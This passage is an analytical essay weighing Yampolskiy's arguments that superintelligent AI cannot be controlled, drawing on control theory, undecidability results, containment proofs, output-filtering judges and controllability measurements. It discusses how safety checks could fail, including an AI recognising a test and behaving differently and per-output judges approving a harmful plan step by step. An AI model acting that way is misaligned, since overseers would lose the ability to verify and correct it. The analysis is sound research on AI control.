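The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy that a controller can achieve when it observes the system. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing, and *I* is the number of bits it learns by observing. Each bit observed therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction. Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the controller can't reduce the entropy, because a flipped random switch is still random. If it first learns the switch's position, which is one bit, it can always set the switch to 0.

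Yampolskiy quotes the result without explaining how it applies to AI. He presumably means that people could not observe enough of a superintelligence to control it. But the bound limits only how much observation can add to control. If the controller also had a button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it would not need to observe the switch. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare such controls to a throttle or a hand brake, which works whatever the state of the system.

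The bound is a more serious obstacle where no such brake exists. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a chaotic system in which uncertainty grows by a factor of at least 2^λ per step, whatever action the controller takes. To hold that system within a narrow range, the controller needs at least λ bits of observation at every step. If uncertainty about what an AI will do doubled with each of its actions, its supervisors would need at least one bit of observation per action to stop that uncertainty from growing, and they would lose control of an AI that acted much faster than they could observe. Yampolskiy could build a real argument on this, but he would have to show that a superintelligence is chaotic in this way and that uncertainty would keep growing whatever action people took.

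### Devices that control each other

Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist David Wolpert, who studied devices that predict, observe or control parts of the universe they belong to. Wolpert proved that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. "Distinguishable" means roughly that any setting of one device can occur together with any setting of the other. Two such devices can't control each other because their settings can conflict. If each has a light and can fix whether the two lights match, someone can set one device to make them match and the other to make them differ, and one of the devices must fail.

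Wolpert's theorem rules out mutual control but permits control in one direction, which is what people want over an AI. If people fully controlled a machine in Wolpert's sense, the machine could not control them in the same way. The result that no device can control itself applies to people and companies as much as to AI, and it doesn't prevent something outside the device from controlling it.

Wolpert also showed that no all-purpose control apparatus can work perfectly in every situation. This result supports Yampolskiy's weaker claim that control will never be complete. It does not rule out an apparatus that controls one kind of system, or one that fails very rarely.

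Brcic and Yampolskiy offer a related result of their own but only sketch its proof. If a self-interested AI is copied by accident, neither copy can perfectly control the other, because each wants the same scarce resource for itself. This is a reasonable warning against letting copies of a selfish system supervise each other. They add that copies could be aligned if each counted the other's interests as its own.

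### From textbook problems to measurements

Control engineers have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same theory. In April 2017, Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, published a column called "The Control Problem", according to the archive in the society's *President's Message* (2026). In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chong describes the AI control problem as one of "controlling controllers" and finds it not very different, at least in principle, from the problems in control textbooks. He thought control engineers could plausibly make important contributions. The comparison is limited because textbook problems include the system's equations, which nobody has for a superintelligence. Engineers have still worked on AI safety. For example, a plenary lecture by Pappas (2025), *Control for A.I. Safety*, is about using ideas from control theory to make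 AI safer when it runs robots, cars and infrastructure.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, found a way to study controllability without equations. They treat a generative model as a closed box and choose a set of prompts, a set of opening contexts and a measurement, such as the length of a reply or how formal it is. They divide the possible measurements into *N* bins, prompt the model repeatedly from one opening, and record which bins it reaches. To be confident, with an error probability of at most δ, of having found every bin that comes up with probability *p* or more, they need a number of samples *m* that is at least *N* and also satisfies

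*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

With ten bins and both δ and *p* at 5%, this takes 104 samples. They repeat the sampling from many starting points and keep only the bins that the model reached from all of them. These bins estimate the controllable set, which is the set of outputs that a user can obtain from nearly any starting point.

In the main test, the researchers asked three small language models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and gave feedback over five turns. None of the models was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even the controllable models often overshot, writing stories that were too formal after feedback that earlier ones were too informal, or the reverse.

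A model that can reach an output may still fail to produce it on request. Among Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones could reach more levels of formality. But without examples, the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers. Image models also did badly when asked for up to 20 objects. The best, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, and the models were worse at putting an object in the right place. Some tasks were much easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a given length.

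These results partly support Yampolskiy, since developers often assume a degree of control they haven't checked. But the larger models were easier to control, which does not fit the curve he sketched, in which control falls as capability rises. We can't infer much about a superintelligence from either point, because the models were small and had no reason to resist. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not apply to other prompts, openings or measurements. Further training might still enable a model to produce an output that no tested prompt could.

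For safety, the reachable set is more useful for checking that no prompt can produce a harmful output. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. A single unsafe output would prove that the unsafe bin is reachable, but finding none would prove much less, because the method doesn't cover anything rarer than *p*. To be 95% sure of seeing an unsafe output that occurs once in a million tries, they would need about 3.7 million samples from each opening. A superintelligence might also recognise the test and behave differently during it, so the samples might not represent its behaviour in use. If one unsafe output could be catastrophic, running the machine millions of times to test it would be unsafe.

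## Arguments from undecidable programs and unpredictable minds

If testing a superintelligence by running it could be fatal, people would want to examine its program before running it. Yampolskiy argues that the theory of computation rules out a general method for checking programs this way. He also argues that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a mind superior to their own.

### A program that does harm when another program halts

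In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

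Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

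Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same reasoning to harm. They described a program called HaltHarm that first runs another program, *T*, in isolation so that *T* cannot hurt anybody, and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* halts, so it does harm exactly when *T* halts. Even with a perfect definition of harm, a procedure that could decide whether any given program does harm could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

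Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. They think it would need this ability to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, and they conclude that no such strategy exists.

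Apart from its limited memory, a laptop meets the same assumption, so the theorem does not depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt seems right, but the reason for it is how much a superintelligence could do, which the theorem doesn't address.

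Their definition of containment also requires the strategy to let every harmless program run, which goes beyond safety. Suppose a checker spends one hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and blocks the program if it finds none. As long as its proofs are sound, it never lets a harmful program through, though it blocks many harmless ones. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the paper, co-author Iyad Rahwan objects that people would not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. A time limit removes that difficulty. It remains uncertain, even given the theorem, whether a cautious checker could ever approve a program useful enough to be worth building.

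*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, says in its summary that "such containment" is impossible. The published version says "total containment" instead, and adds that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as people like, though never zero. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic about approximation. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes, without proof, that even an approximate way of sorting possible minds into safe and unsafe is "likely to be unlearnable", because the number of relevant features is exponential.

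Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. Among all programs of a given size that start from a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. The paper reports that about 40 programs of size five remained unresolved, so nobody knew whether the best known candidate, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver of that size. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the candidate. People can therefore solve some cases of a problem that is undecidable in general, though the methods must become more complex without limit as the programs grow.

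Yampolskiy uses Rice's theorem to argue that people cannot automatically test candidate AIs for safety. He calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", which misreads the term, since a property is either non-trivial or not. He is still right that no automatic test works for every program. He cites Alfonseca's result separately, when he discusses confining an AI to an isolated "box", and notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

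### One program or every program

The main reply to both results is that engineers only need to verify one program, and they can choose which one to write, so they don't need a test that works for every program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to work out how to control an intelligent machine that already exists.

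The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes the same point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers have formally verified an operating system even though no procedure can verify every program. CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

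This reply is correct about the theorem. A question about a single program is never undecidable, because either a procedure that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" gives the right answer. Finding out which one does can be very difficult. A program of a few lines could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it would never find one. CSER is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that programs are hard to predict only when somebody deliberately makes them so. It does concede that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

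The undecidability argument still has defenders. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. The same objection applies, because a system that could run any program need not run those whose behavior is undecidable.

Neither Russell nor CSER was answering Yampolskiy. Russell wrote the passage before Yampolskiy's paper, and CSER's reply addresses the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues and does not mention him. Few people have answered Yampolskiy directly, and most of them did so in forum comments. His 2024 book seems to have received little or no critical review. News reports such as Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* present his argument without quoting a critic.

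### From a theorem to a forecast

Yampolskiy accepts that Russell's reply is correct in theory. His answer is that the first general AI will probably not come from people who design for safety. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference might have 10,000 attendees, of whom perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop. That is 1%. He then generously counts each safety researcher as ten times as productive as anyone else:

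(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

This leaves about a 91% chance that people will have to deal with what he calls an "arbitrary AI", and he concludes that they will probably not avoid the limits Rice discovered.

The argument has moved here from a theorem to a forecast. Rice's theorem holds however many people work on safety, but this estimate rises to about 53% if 1,000 of the 10,000 attendees do. The meaning of "arbitrary" has also changed, from a requirement that a procedure work for every program to a description of a program that nobody chose for its safety. An AI built without regard for safety is still one particular program, so although it might be very hard to verify, the difficulty would not follow from Rice's theorem.

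The forecast also assumes that every researcher is equally likely to build the first general AI. In 2026, a few large companies train the most capable models, so their methods matter much more than attendance at a workshop. These companies employ safety researchers and train their models to avoid harm. If that counts as building with safety in mind, the chance that the first general AI will be built this way is far above 9%.

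Yampolskiy's standard is stricter, however. He asks for safety "from the ground up", and current methods do not provide it. Developers train models on human preferences, have them criticise their own answers against written principles, or add filters that block harmful outputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that all of these methods are learned and none comes with a proof. By Yampolskiy's standard, the chance that current methods would produce a verified general AI is close to zero.

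Yampolskiy has a better argument than the estimate. "We don't program AI," he told Courthouse News, because modern systems learn from data and people don't really know what they have learned. Russell's own passage supports him, since Russell wrote that people would also have little chance with methods that guarantee they won't understand the result. Russell's examples were copying a brain into a computer and evolving programs by simulation. Yampolskiy wrote that a large amount of effort was going into both, but the leading developers train large neural networks instead. People partly understand such networks, but nobody understands a large one well enough to verify it. This supports the claim that nobody has verified advanced AI, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible.

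Yampolskiy also makes a stronger claim, which von Wendt and Ellen repeat in their summary in *Limits to the controllability of AGI*. If a system is not algorithmic, like a neural network, then "by definition you don't control it". But a neural network is an algorithm. It performs a long list of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and people can inspect every number in it, although they have trouble working out what the numbers mean.

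### AI designed to be checked

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should not start from arbitrary AIs. They assume that people have written a judge function, a program that marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not. Developers would begin with small components proven acceptable and combine them only through operations that preserve this property. This method could produce infinitely many AIs, all proven acceptable.

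The components would also have to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has *L* bits, somebody could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and apply the judge to every output. Alignment is therefore decidable but impractical to check. An input of 40 characters at eight bits each has about 10^96 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

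Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge examines each output as the AI produces it, and a safe default replaces anything the judge rejects, so nobody has to verify the network itself. The guarantee is real, but it depends entirely on the judge. A judge can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, one of their examples, but it would have much more trouble evaluating the design of a new drug whose side effects appear ten years later. A judge that sees one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

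The original difficulty returns with AI agents, because an agent runs a model in a loop, feeding its outputs and their results back to it, and the loop may never end even though each run of the model does. Melo and colleagues would force the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. The HaltHarm argument then fails, because if *T* must stop within a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps and see what it does. But an AI that always halts can still do harm first, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes the question of alignment decidable without making the AI aligned.

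They also suggest giving the AI a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward, so that stopping becomes the better choice. This works only if the AI pursues the goal its designers gave it, which the check was supposed to establish.

### Predicting a superior mind

Even with a perfect definition of harm, a judge would have to foresee the consequences of a superintelligence's actions. Yampolskiy offers a short proof that people cannot fully do this. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

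This proof is right about individual moves in chess, since a club player who could always predict the strongest program's next move could play as well as the program by copying it. But the player can still predict that the program will make only legal moves and will win. Predicting the result requires knowing the program's goal and that it is good at achieving it, but not which moves it will make.

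Safety depends mostly on results. If people knew that a superintelligence wanted to cure a disease without hurting anyone, they could expect it to succeed even if they could not foresee any of its steps. Yampolskiy could answer that the result the chess player foresees is defeat, and that people will not know a superintelligence's goals as surely as they know a chess program's. Both points are fair, but they imply that the danger comes from uncertainty about goals, which the proof does not address.

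The proof also shows only that nobody can predict every decision. A beginner can often predict that a chess program will recapture a queen. Someone who ran a second copy from the same position with the same settings could see the program's moves in advance without being good at chess. Using a copy of a superintelligence in this way would be safe only if people could contain the copy. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the result as proved but not rigorous, and add a question about the definition of "superhuman".

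Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the economists Foster and Young that, in some strategic situations, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from observed actions alone. The theorem does not require a difference in intelligence, so it also applies to people dealing with each other. People can also study an AI's code and internal workings, which the theorem does not cover.

### Explaining and verifying

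Yampolskiy argues that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. Part of his argument is that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, while the number of possible minds is unlimited. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more items than containers, some items must share a container. One brain therefore cannot hold a different complete model of every possible mind, so there must be some minds it cannot completely model.

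This is valid, but it doesn't show that any AI people might build is one of those minds. It also concerns complete models, which people seldom need. No engineer has a complete model of an airliner in their head, so engineers divide the work, write things down and rely on summaries. A defender could reply that designers made the parts of an airliner easy to understand separately, which nobody did for the parts of a trained network. That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it isn't a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as unproved. They count one version of incomprehensibility as proved, but that version defines comprehending something as being able to produce a proof.

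Unverifiability is the claim that nobody can be certain a complex system is correct. Any person or program that checks a proof may make mistakes, so another has to check their work, and so on without end. A proof may also establish the wrong thing. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in a piece of code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

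These points rule out certainty but not a high degree of confidence, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors took him years, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying, without knowing how he found them. People could likewise require an AI to prove that a design is safe in a form that a small, well-tested program can check. They would still have to state exactly what "safe" means, the same problem that Melo and colleagues leave to the judge.

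Löb's theorem is a more specific obstacle for a machine that redesigns itself. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary, a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. An AI therefore could not use its own rules of reasoning to prove that a successor with the same rules will reach only true conclusions. It could still prove narrower claims, such as that the successor cannot send more than ten messages an hour.

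### Whether the less intelligent can stay in control

A general claim about intelligence underlies all these arguments. "Less intelligent agents (people) can't permanently control more intelligent agents," Yampolskiy writes in a passage of the book that Courthouse News quotes. Babies influence their far more intelligent parents but don't control them. A baby's crying can get both parents out of bed several times a night, which looks like a counterexample, but the parents decide what the baby eats and where it lives, and they have it vaccinated even when it protests.

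The baby is safe because its parents care about it, and it did nothing to make them care. The example therefore supports Yampolskiy's claim about control, but it also shows that the weaker side can survive a large gap in intelligence. People would have to give a superintelligence the motives that parents evolved to have, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

An organism without any intelligence can also control an animal. One fungus that infects carpenter ants makes an ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf before it dies, in a place that helps the fungus spread. The fungus works from inside the ant, and evolution has adapted it to its victim over millions of years. People also have access to the inside of the AI systems they build, and can copy, pause and edit them. But the superintelligence in Yampolskiy's worst case keeps redesigning itself, which an ant cannot do to resist the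 fungus, and people would have far less time to adapt than the fungus had.
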